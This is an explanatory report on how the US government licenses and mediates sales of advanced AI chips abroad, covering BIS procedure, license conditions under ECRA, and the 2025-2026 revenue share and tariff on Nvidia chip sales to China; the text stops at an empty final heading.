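# Government mediation of private sales of advanced chips to foreign states under export controls

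## What are export controls on advanced chips, and when does a government mediate a sale?

Export controls bar companies from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without their government's permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, the EAR have covered the most powerful artificial intelligence processors. Private firms, above all the California company Nvidia, design and sell these chips, but many sales cannot go ahead until BIS issues an export license, which permits a specified shipment to a specified buyer for a specified use.

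Since 2025 the US government has also used its power over licenses to obtain payments from sellers, commitments from buyers, and diplomatic terms from the governments of the countries where the buyers are located. Government mediation is official involvement in the terms of a private sale beyond approving or refusing it. Whether an arrangement fits that description is not always obvious and depends a good deal on how ordinary licensing works.

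### What the controls cover

An advanced chip is a processor for training or running AI that performs above the thresholds in the export rules. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that such chips perform enormous numbers of calculations at the same time. Only a few companies can make them, and they need a special kind of fast memory that is also scarce. Supply therefore lags behind demand, so selling a chip to one country leaves a customer elsewhere still waiting.

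The same advanced chip can often serve civilian or military purposes. GAO, Congress's audit office, lists AI, communications products, medical devices and weapons among the applications of advanced semiconductors. In its most recent chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS is concerned about AI models that could help to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks from a new license requirement because BIS judges that they pose no comparable threat. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also traces the controls partly to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state seeks to use commercial advances for military purposes.

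BIS released the first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. Nvidia now needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. It responded with the A800 and H800, which fell below the control threshold because they exchanged data with neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

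A year later BIS changed its criteria to total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then produced the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer cores but with fast memory that made it good at running trained models. In 2025 BIS required a license for that chip too. The H200 is considerably more powerful than the H20, and Nvidia did not weaken it for the Chinese market.

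### Why US rules reach a chip from Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and factories in Taiwan make them, so a chip sold to a buyer in Asia may never enter the United States. US export rules can still cover it through the foreign direct product rule, which BIS sets out in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. Under this rule, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if American technology went into it in either of two ways. The item may be the "direct product" of listed technology or software, meaning what that technology immediately yields. Or it may come from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, such as a testing machine, is itself the product of listed US technology. A chip designed in California with controlled software and built on production lines with American machines can meet both conditions.

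The chip must also fall in one of the listed classes of advanced computing items, and it must be bound for a place or buyer that the rule covers. In the November 2024 text, that meant certain groups of countries, plus any company worldwide whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in Macau or Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The rule now covers destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the decision to keep that scope a major development. Meeting these conditions makes the EAR apply, but doesn't by itself mean that a sale needs a license. The exporter must then check the item, destination, use and user against the license requirements.

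The route a chip takes still matters. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on H200-class chips for China, but only for exports from the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps the stricter policy for identical chips shipped to China from Taiwan or anywhere else abroad. To qualify for the relaxed policy, a seller must bring the chips into the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. Entry also exposes the chips to import duties. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds rose at the same time.

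### One application, from exporter to decision

Suppose an American firm wants to ship H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. It files an application that names the chips, the quantity, the parties and the end user, meaning whoever will use the chips rather than the dealers and freight companies that handle them on the way. Under BIS's procedural rules, *Part 750* of the EAR, a 90-day review period then begins.

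Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and any that gives no reasoned recommendation in that time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. It then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days to decide. A final five days are allowed for an appeal to the President, bringing the total to 90 days.

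The actual wait can be longer because several steps don't count toward the official processing time. Officials may run a pre-license check to confirm that the recipient exists and is reliable. They may ask the buyer's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. They may also propose conditions to the applicant and wait for agreement. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and the rule allows time "to negotiate modifications", so even a routine license involves some negotiation. The license caps quantity and dollar value, usually lasts four years, and can be revoked without notice.

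The reviewers' starting position matters as much as the steps of the review. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS expressly said in October 2023 that a presumption of denial still leaves room for approval. But the policy affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year because firms are more willing to apply when they have a better chance of approval.

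Even a well-designed license can fail through diversion, the movement of a licensed item to an unapproved buyer, place or use. Smuggling is the crudest way to get chips past the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

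Renting is harder to classify because a Chinese firm can use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet without the chips moving. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS addressed this in November 2026 by requiring a license for chips going to any data center that supplies companies from China or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 570 chips if each scores 21,000, the ceiling for case-by-case review under the January rule.

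### Five uses of the licensing power

Officials can simply approve or refuse an application. Neither response is mediation, because neither changes the terms between seller and buyer, even though a refusal may cost the seller billions of dollars.

Officials can also attach security conditions to a license, such as limits on use, inspections or reports. A license permits a sale to one particular buyer for one use, so a condition that holds the buyer to that use mostly spells out what BIS approved. Calling that mediation would be a stretch, since nearly every conditional license would then count as a mediated sale. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS requires the recipient to screen its remote customers, which is an ordinary security condition. It also requires the exporter to certify that the sale will delay no order from an American customer, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau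 will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States. BIS justifies these terms on security grounds too, since it does not want China's computing capacity to outgrow America's. But they are also commercial terms, because they determine whom a company serves first and how much it may sell, so a government that sets them is mediating the sale, though mildly.

A government clearly mediates a sale when it charges money for allowing it. In August 2025, BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025, President Trump announced a 25 percent share for the H200. This kind of payment, called a revenue share, gives the government a financial stake in the sale.

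Officials can also broker a sale by negotiating with the buyer's government so that it can take place, as the United States did with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025. The ordinary licensing procedure includes a more limited exchange between governments. Under *Part 750*, when BIS would otherwise have to refuse a license, the Secretary of State can ask the foreign government to vouch for the end use, and BIS issues the license within five days of getting the assurance. That exchange concerns only the end use of one shipment, so it belongs with the security conditions. It becomes brokering, and therefore mediation, once the two governments start to bargain over how many chips will go or what the buyer's side will give in return.

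Lastly, a government can trade its permission for something unrelated to the goods. In mid-2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for China. According to the Congressional Research Service, it dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. Nothing about the software or its users had changed. Such trades count as mediation, even when the terms of the private sales stay the same, because the companies' access to the market depends on what a foreign government concedes in a separate negotiation. The practice is controversial, and some former US officials say that Washington used to reject Chinese attempts to bargain over export controls in this way.

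Real arrangements mix these uses. The H200 policy combined case-by-case review with security conditions and a payment. It followed an October 2025 summit at which, ABC News reports, Trump said he had discussed chip purchases with China's president, Xi Jinping.

### Is the buyer a foreign state?

When people speak of selling chips "to China" or "to the Emirates", the buyer is usually a company rather than a government. The rules for advanced chips depend mostly on where that company has its headquarters, regardless of whether the state owns it.

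US export licensing rules treat a private Chinese platform company, such as one that runs an online marketplace, as Chinese wherever it operates, even though it is not part of the Chinese state. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS confirmed that the license requirement applies to such firms worldwide. The January 2026 rule is stricter on sales to the company abroad than at home. An H200 for its data center in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, while the same chip for its subsidiary in Europe faces a presumption of denial. The Chinese government can also intervene in a sale. Its regulators raised security objections to the H20 after the US government had approved it, and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip, so a willing private buyer may need approval from both governments.

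A state-linked Emirati firm, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi, needs a license mainly because of where it is. The United Arab Emirates belongs to one of the country groups for which BIS requires licenses for advanced chips, so a purely private Emirati company would need one too. Ownership matters too, but in the November 2026 rule the concern is ownership from China or another embargoed country. BIS tells chip exporters and data centers to find out whether anyone from those countries owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly. The firm's link to the Emirati state becomes important in brokering, because a government with influence over the buyer can make promises on its behalf.

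The buyer that comes closest to being a foreign state is a company owned by a sovereign wealth fund, a state's own investment fund. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's fund, is an example. Public money pays for its chips, and the state is its ultimate owner. The chip rules still apply the same tests of location and headquarters. They don't test whether the buyer is a state, though BIS has written a rule for Iran that covers government involvement. *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a BIS table, lists the Iranian government's presence in a transaction as one of that rule's triggers.

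Taken literally, "sale to a foreign state" is accurate for the wealth fund's company, arguable for the Emirati firm and wrong for the Chinese platform. The phrase is still useful as a looser label because in all three cases a foreign government can assist, block or bargain over the sale.

### Main events, October 2022 to November 2026

Dates up to August 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service, and later ones ABC News, BIS, Wise and Morrison Foerster.

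- **October 7, 2022:** BIS releases its first controls on AI chips for China.
- **January 2023:** BIS extends them to Macau.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- **April 2025:** Nvidia discloses that it needs a license to sell the H20 to China.
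- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July 2025:** BIS lifts the license requirement on chip-design software after the rare-earth deal.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves H20 sales, with 15 percent of proceeds for the US government.
- **December 2025:** Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent payment.
- **January 15, 2026:** Case-by-case review begins for H200-class chips exported from the United States to China and Macau.
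- **May 31, 2026:** BIS confirms that license requirements follow China-based companies worldwide.
- **November 19, 2026:** BIS restricts remote access, requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

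## What may a government require before it grants an export license?

BIS can require almost anything that helps keep a chip with the approved buyer. It may also be able to require things that benefit the United States only in other ways, such as a new factory, depending on how one reads the purposes Congress wrote into ECRA.

### The power and its limits

ECRA is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, "War and National Defense," starting at section 4801. Under section 4812, the president "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreign company ships them. This power also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The president must use it to carry out the policy in section 4811, so that policy also limits what the government can demand.

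Section 4811 lets the government use export controls only after considering their full effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for certain purposes. The government may restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. It may also restrict items when necessary to "further significantly" US foreign policy or to meet declared international obligations.

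Some purposes in the longer list that follows are narrow, such as keeping items out of programs for weapons of mass destruction. Others are very broad: preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defense industrial base (roughly, the firms and workers that supply the armed forces), and carrying out foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". Congress also wanted American companies to stay competitive abroad, and it noted that controls the United States imposes alone work less well on goods that foreign firms sell widely. These aims can conflict. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes balancing security against export competitiveness as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades.

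The last paragraph of section 4811, which is the most awkward, allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the preceding ten paragraphs. Read literally, it would require every license decision to advance everything from human rights to cooperation with NATO forces, which no decision could do. A more workable reading is that officials can't pick one objective and ignore the others, and in particular can't ignore the words "only to the extent necessary". Much of the dispute over unusual conditions depends on whether that reading is right.

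Most of the practical powers belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult State, Defense and Energy. Under section 4813 of the U.S. Code, Commerce can require licenses and impose "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" who use them. It can suspend or revoke a license, demand information, monitor shipments, and inspect or seize goods. It can also take any other action "necessary to carry out this subchapter" that no other law prohibits. Congress did not list the kinds of conditions Commerce may impose, so the limits have to come from ECRA's purposes and from specific prohibitions, such as its ban on fees for license applications.

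### How a requirement gets into a license

Congress left the design of the review largely to the executive branch. Section 4814 of the U.S. Code states Congress's nonbinding view that licensing should be consistent with a 1995 executive order. Under BIS's procedural rules, the Energy Department looks mainly at nuclear proliferation, the Defense Department at national security and regional stability, and the State Department at a wider range that includes national security, regional stability, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. BIS's licensing policy for advanced chips is part of its regional stability controls, so the Defense Department has an obvious interest in chip exports.

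A department can recommend approving a sale with conditions instead of opposing it outright. If it recommends refusal, it must cite both the statute and the regulation that support it. If departments disagree, only an official whom the Senate has confirmed, or who is properly acting in such a post, can appeal from the Operating Committee to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and only the head of the department can appeal from there to the Export Administration Review Board. Departments presumably do not often ask a cabinet secretary to appeal over just the wording of a condition.

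When BIS notifies a company that it intends to refuse a license, the company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the company by the 45th day after the notice that it has changed its decision, the refusal becomes final. The company then has another 45 days to appeal.

Under BIS's January 2026 rule, a company that wants case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China must first certify a list of facts about supply, security and the customer. These certifications are not license conditions in the strict sense, but BIS relies on what applicants tell it when it grants licenses, and a false or misleading statement makes the license void from the day of issue.

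BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) distinguishes license conditions from "riders". A condition imposes a duty on the parties named on the license, and breaking it violates the EAR. A rider only explains existing requirements or reminds the parties of them. It creates no duty of its own, but an exporter that has received one can hardly claim later that it didn't know the requirements. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, where the license requires it, get their written acknowledgment.

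### The ordinary conditions

Until December 2014, BIS routinely wrote conditions such as "no military end use" and "stated end user(s) only" into licenses. It then dropped them from most licenses as redundant, because a license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. For example, BIS says a company licensed to ship equipment to three customers can't add a fourth just because the license doesn't forbid it. Reviewers still add explicit conditions when an application is too vague to show what the company plans to do.

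A requirement to name the end user prevents an approved buyer from acting as a front for one that BIS would have refused. A limit on resale addresses the same danger after delivery, when someone may offer the buyer a higher price for the chips. The buyer can't pass them on without further permission, even to another respectable company.

Limits on use address the risk that a buyer keeps the chips but uses them for prohibited work. For H200-class sales to China, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The ban also covers remote access by users with these purposes. A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to give model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) to any user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. This term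 matters because an army may not need the chips if it can get a model trained on them.

Site security is meant to stop theft and unauthorized use. The January rule requires a description of the buyer's physical security. BIS tried something similar in 2024, when it offered foreign data centers preapproval so they could receive chips faster. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to describe their customers and security measures, and that the host government would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe.

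Inspections check whether the claims in an application are true. If the buyer or its government blocks a pre-license check, reviewers take that into account. The laboratory test for H200-class chips is meant to catch an exporter that ships chips more powerful than the ones it described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale.

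Reporting lets BIS notice changes that an inspector might miss. An exporter of H200-class chips to China must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. It must also report how many of the chips it has shipped in the United States, so that BIS can apply the 50 percent cap on sales to China. BIS measures that cap by total processing performance rather than by the number of chips.

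A company that breaches a license condition risks administrative or criminal penalties. BIS can also revoke the license, stop a shipment, order the return of goods in transit, or deny the company export privileges. Under Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a denial order can restrict a company's dealings in any items under the EAR and suspend or revoke all its outstanding licenses. For a chip seller with customers in dozens of countries, this could easily hurt more than a fine. A foreign buyer with no assets in the United States has less to fear from an American court, but a denial order can cut it off from the replacement parts and next generation of chips it needs.

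### Which chip exports need a license now

BIS changed its license requirements with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The table combines the rule with the requirements that BIS confirmed in May.

| Sale of an advanced chip | License needed? |
|---|---|
| To a buyer in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Macau | Yes |
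| To a buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or end user qualifies as a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary, in which case the exporter reports the sale |
| To a company anywhere whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters is in Group D:5 or Macau | Yes |
| For a data center anywhere that the seller knows will give such companies more than 12 million units of processing performance | Yes |
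| To other buyers in other countries, such as a German carmaker for its own use | Generally no |

The table covers Groups D:1 (countries that BIS treats as a national security concern), D:4 (countries that raise concerns about missile technology) and D:5 (arms-embargoed countries). Many countries belong to more than one group. The new rule restored the license requirements for all three groups. The five additional countries are included because the Commerce Secretary considered the risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A seller to the United Arab Emirates must also check a separate change, because BIS announced on July 10, 2026 that Commerce was easing its controls on that country.

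BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad to November 17, 2023, earlier than the May announcement suggests. The new rule adds control over computing power that such companies rent. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has not formally abandoned that position. It controls the chips that go into the data center, and requires a license based on what the seller knows about the future tenants.

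Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work and resources as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting its Chinese customers between two such sites. The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. It still covers chips that are built into a foreign-made server. Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up sites, among other points.

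### A license for 10,000 chips

Suppose an American exporter wants to sell 10,000 H200-class chips to a Malaysian company, which will put them in a data center in Johor and rent them out. The company has no Chinese owners, but the sale needs a license because the company is in Malaysia and its headquarters is not in the United States.

If each chip again scores 21,000 units of processing performance, the whole order comes to 210 million units, and the data-center threshold is a little under 6 percent of that. The operator plans to rent 2,000 of the chips to companies headquartered in China. Those chips total 42 million units, three and a half times the threshold, so the exporter would need a license under the data-center control even if Malaysia were not on the list.

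Defense Department reviewers object to the Chinese tenants. BIS tells the exporter that it intends to refuse the license but would reconsider if the operator kept those tenants below the threshold. The operator agrees to a maximum of 500 chips, or 10.5 million units. American officials visit the site in Johor, with the Malaysian government's cooperation, and find that the building exists and the company is what it claims to be. BIS then approves the sale on the condition that the operator keep the chips at that site, exclude military users, admit inspectors, and send a list of its larger customers every quarter.

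At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the value limit on the license is $300 million. Unless the license provides otherwise, the exporter may exceed that figure by up to 10 percent if prices rise, but it can't ship more than 10,000 chips. It has four years to deliver them.

A year later, a Chinese customer asks for 100 more chips, which would bring the Chinese tenants to 600 chips and 12.6 million units. That would break the operator's promise and cross the threshold, so the operator needs new permission before it agrees. It also needs permission to move 1,000 chips to a sister site in Thailand, because that would be a reexport to a place the license does not mention.

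Most of these requirements would not apply if the operator belonged to a qualifying American company. The exporter would not need a license merely because the chips were going to Malaysia and would only have to report the sale, though the limit on Chinese tenants would still apply. If BIS took Malaysia off the list, so that anyone could send such chips there without a license, its procedural rules would release the exporter and the operator from the special conditions, because those would not apply to a license-free sale. Both would remain liable for earlier breaches.

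### Five conditions against the statute

Inspections are the easiest condition to defend legally, because Congress expressly authorized Commerce to inspect goods, monitor shipments and obtain information, and made robust monitoring part of ECRA's policy. In practice, American inspectors have no police powers in Johor, so they depend on the operator's consent and the host government's goodwill, and BIS can do little more than make access a term of the sale.

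A ban on military users is nearly as safe legally. It serves the first purpose Congress named, to keep significant military help from countries that might use it against the United States. BIS may be unable to detect a breach, particularly when the user is remote, but that would make the ban less effective without affecting the legal power to impose it.

The government has a stronger legal basis for requiring a buyer to remove a rival's equipment when that equipment could expose the chips. Suppose BIS asks the Malaysian operator to remove networking gear made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. If the gear is in the same data center as the chips, and officials have reason to think it could give outsiders access, the request is a form of site security. Section 4812 also requires the president to protect American technology from unauthorized transfer. If the gear is instead in Malaysia's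 mobile phone network, which has no connection to the data center, the government could cite the provision of section 4812 that requires the president to seek other governments' cooperation in imposing similar controls. This is a weak basis because the provision concerns other countries' export controls, not what their phone companies buy. A better argument would be that reducing Chinese influence over allied networks is a foreign policy aim, but the government would then have to show that restricting these chips is necessary to advance that aim significantly.

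Requiring exporters to invest in US factories has a stronger basis in the statute than many critics might expect. In section 4812 of the U.S. Code, Congress told the president to use this authority to "strengthen the United States industrial base" for current and future defense requirements and to maintain American leadership in manufacturing. Section 4815 directs Commerce to run a licensing procedure that carries out those requirements, and nothing in the power to attach conditions limits it to narrow security measures. Advanced chips go into weapons, and the United States relies on factories in Taiwan for Nvidia's. A condition requiring an exporter to put part of its earnings into an American chip plant would do what Congress explicitly asked for. BIS has arguably already moved in this direction, since its January rule makes exporters protect American customers' orders and access to factory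 capacity.

The best reply begins with whether the restriction is necessary. If the chips are safe to send to this buyer, BIS has no need to restrict the sale, and so no ground for demanding a factory in return for allowing it. If they are dangerous, a factory in Arizona does not make them less so. Congress also addressed the defense industrial base specifically in section 4815, which requires reviewers to assess how an export would affect that base and to refuse a license if the effect would be significantly negative. Congress defined this as a loss of supply, production or skilled jobs that matter to national security. Because the test concerns harm from the export itself, it supports the supply guarantees in the January rule, which are meant to prevent such harm, but it doesn't obviously support a demand for benefits unrelated to the shipment.

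The necessity argument is a little too simple, because many sales are neither safe nor plainly dangerous. Officials might reasonably accept a small military risk if the sale also made the United States stronger, and to "strengthen" an industrial base surely means more than to avoid damaging it. Still, the critics seem right about most investment pledges. Requiring one is defensible only when Chinese orders would take up factory capacity that American defense suppliers need and the exporter pays for enough new capacity to replace it. A general promise to spend billions in the United States lacks that connection to the sale. Because ECRA limits court review, BIS may never have to defend requiring such a promise in court.

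An unrelated trade concession is even harder to justify. For example, BIS might license the 10,000 chips only if Malaysia lowers its tariff on American beef. One argument for this demand is that Congress made carrying out foreign policy a purpose of export controls and did not define foreign policy. Human rights and democracy come after the word "including", so they are examples rather than a complete list. Trade has always been part of foreign policy, and presidents routinely use one issue to bargain over another. A defender can add that BIS could lawfully refuse the license altogether, so a conditional offer leaves Malaysia no worse off.

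BIS may refuse a license only for reasons that ECRA allows, and officials cannot make the price of beef one of them simply by wanting it to be. ECRA permits controls "only to the extent necessary," a limit that would exclude almost nothing if every benefit a president can obtain abroad counted as foreign policy. Congress also wanted a transparent and predictable system, with controls focused on technologies that could pose a serious security threat. Officials who refuse a license must give the applicant the statutory and regulatory basis in writing, and it is hard to see which regulation they would cite for beef. The 2025 exchange of chip-design software for rare-earth magnets was less extreme, since American arms makers need such magnets and the government could claim to be protecting the defense industrial base.

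A license is also poorly suited to securing a concession of this kind, because the exporter can't change Malaysia's tariffs and license conditions bind only the parties named on the license. BIS would have to get the concession before it approved the sale. If Malaysia later raised the tariff again, the main remedy within the licensing system would be to revoke the license, which would punish the exporter even if it had kept all its own commitments.

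## How did the United States come to charge for chip sales to China, and what followed?

The United States has introduced a charge on chip sales to China twice. In August 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 on the understanding that it would get 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 it imposed a 25 percent import duty that applies to the more powerful H200 on its way to China. Both charges seem to have raised only a fraction of what they could have, mainly because the Chinese government let in so few of the chips.

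### The H20 and the 15 percent share

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China. Chinese customers were buying many H20s at the time. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended on April 27, even though the requirement came more than two weeks before the quarter ended. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had committed to buy. Nvidia (2026) later reported that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20 in memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips), so Nvidia couldn't avoid it by selling a similar chip under another name.

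The freeze lasted until the summer. Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had begun reviewing H20 applications in late July. Accounts differ on when the government issued the first licenses. Fortune (2025) puts them in July, while Nvidia later reported that they came in August. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, cite a newspaper report that the Commerce Department started issuing them on Friday, August 8, two days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang met President Trump. It seems more likely that the government changed its mind in July and issued the first licenses in August.

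By August 10, it was public that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the H20 in China, and that its rival AMD would pay the same share on its MI308 chip. Lowenkron and Sasso got this from one unnamed person. An Nvidia spokesperson told them only that the company followed US export rules and hadn't shipped H20s to China for months. Later that month, Fortune described the 15 percent cut as a plan the administration had announced.

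Had H20 sales gone back to their level of early 2025, 15 percent would have come to about $690 million a quarter.

### Did anyone write it down, or pay it?

On August 27, 2025, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement", Fortune reported. The terms might still have been in the licenses or a private letter, since the government normally keeps licensing information confidential. Without a published rule, outsiders could not check what counted as revenue, when payment was due, which part of the government would receive it, or what would happen if a company did not pay.

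No payment could have been due by then in any case. Nvidia said on the same call that some Chinese customers had received licenses but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. Three months later, it had made only about $50 million from H20 sales under the licenses, according to a summary of its November 2025 filing (Game Industry Library, 2025). That was roughly 1 percent of H20 revenue in the quarter when the restriction began.

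The government could have collected at most about $7.5 million from Nvidia by that point, which is 15 percent of $50 million. It is unclear whether it collected that much. In its report for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, Nvidia wrote of the H20 licenses that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that Nvidia had been unable to sell its H20 inventory. That account doesn't mention a payment to Washington. Elsewhere in the report, Nvidia warns in general terms that licenses may include "financial or economic requirements" that it or its customers cannot meet or choose not to.

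The H20 share is therefore best understood as an announced price for sales that hardly happened. But it showed that the administration was willing to ask for money and that the two companies were apparently willing to pay.

### The H200: from a share of sales to an import duty

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States got 25 percent of the sales. Huang had lobbied for such a change for months, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The announcement did not change any rule, and H200s for China still faced a presumption of denial until January. Nvidia applied anyway on December 19 to send 445,000 H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated local news report on documents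 that Congress later released.

The administration carried out the announcement with two measures. On January 13, 2026, BIS released the rule that moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review. On January 14, Trump imposed an import duty under Section 232 of a 1962 statute, which lets the president adjust imports to protect national security. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* reports that the duty was 25 percent and applied to "certain advanced computing chips", including the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

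The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists only the conditions on chipmaking capacity for US customers, screening by the Chinese buyer, and independent testing in the United States, and doesn't mention money.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether the condition on capacity is met. Nvidia said in its July 2026 report that it faced supply constraints as it moved to newer generations of chips, so any factory time or memory used for new H200s might have served American buyers instead. H200s it had already made would not divert that capacity, and Nvidia evidently had some, since it took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments.

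The testing condition is also what makes the duty work, because it turns chips made in Taiwan into US imports.

### The route from Taiwan to China

Suppose BIS has licensed Nvidia to sell H200s to a company in Shanghai. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chips, and Nvidia has them shipped to the United States. The duty is due when they enter the country. An independent laboratory then tests a sample, and if the chips pass, Nvidia can export them to China under its license. Chinese officials must also approve the shipment's entry before the customer can receive it.

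Most other H200s avoid the duty, either because they never enter the United States or because they qualify for an exemption. Axios quotes a White House fact sheet that exempts chips imported to "support the buildout of the U.S. technology supply chain" and to strengthen domestic manufacturing capacity for products derived from semiconductors. That wording is loose, but it seems meant to exempt chips that stay in the country and go into American data centers. A chip that enters only for testing before being shipped to China clearly doesn't fit it.

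| Route of an H200 made in Taiwan | Does it enter the United States? | 25 percent duty? |
|---|---|---|
| To China, through US testing | Yes | Yes |
| To an American data center | Yes | Apparently not, if it counts as part of the US buildout |
| Directly to a buyer in Germany | No | No |
| Directly to China | No | No, but BIS presumes that it will refuse the license |

The January measure is formally a general tariff on a class of chips, but in practice it works as a charge on sales to China. Axios calls it "largely a condition" that allows Nvidia to send its chips there.

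Importers can often get duties refunded when they re-export goods, but a refund here would defeat the purpose of charging for chip sales to China. Nvidia's filing suggests that the company gets no such refund. In it, Nvidia lists the 25 percent tariff among the consequences of the licensing program and says it has been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to its customers.

With a tariff, companies no longer had to rely on an understanding with the administration, since a tariff has a published rate and a customs service that collects it. The duty also has a different legal footing, because the Constitution's Export Clause bans taxes on exports but not on imports. But the duty is riskier for the seller than a share of revenue. A company that sold nothing under the H20 arrangement owed nothing, whereas an importer of H200s owes the duty before the Chinese customer has the chips. If Beijing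 then turns the shipment away, the company may have paid 25 percent on goods it can't deliver. A careful seller would therefore import only as many chips as it was confident of getting into China.

### What the charge amounts to

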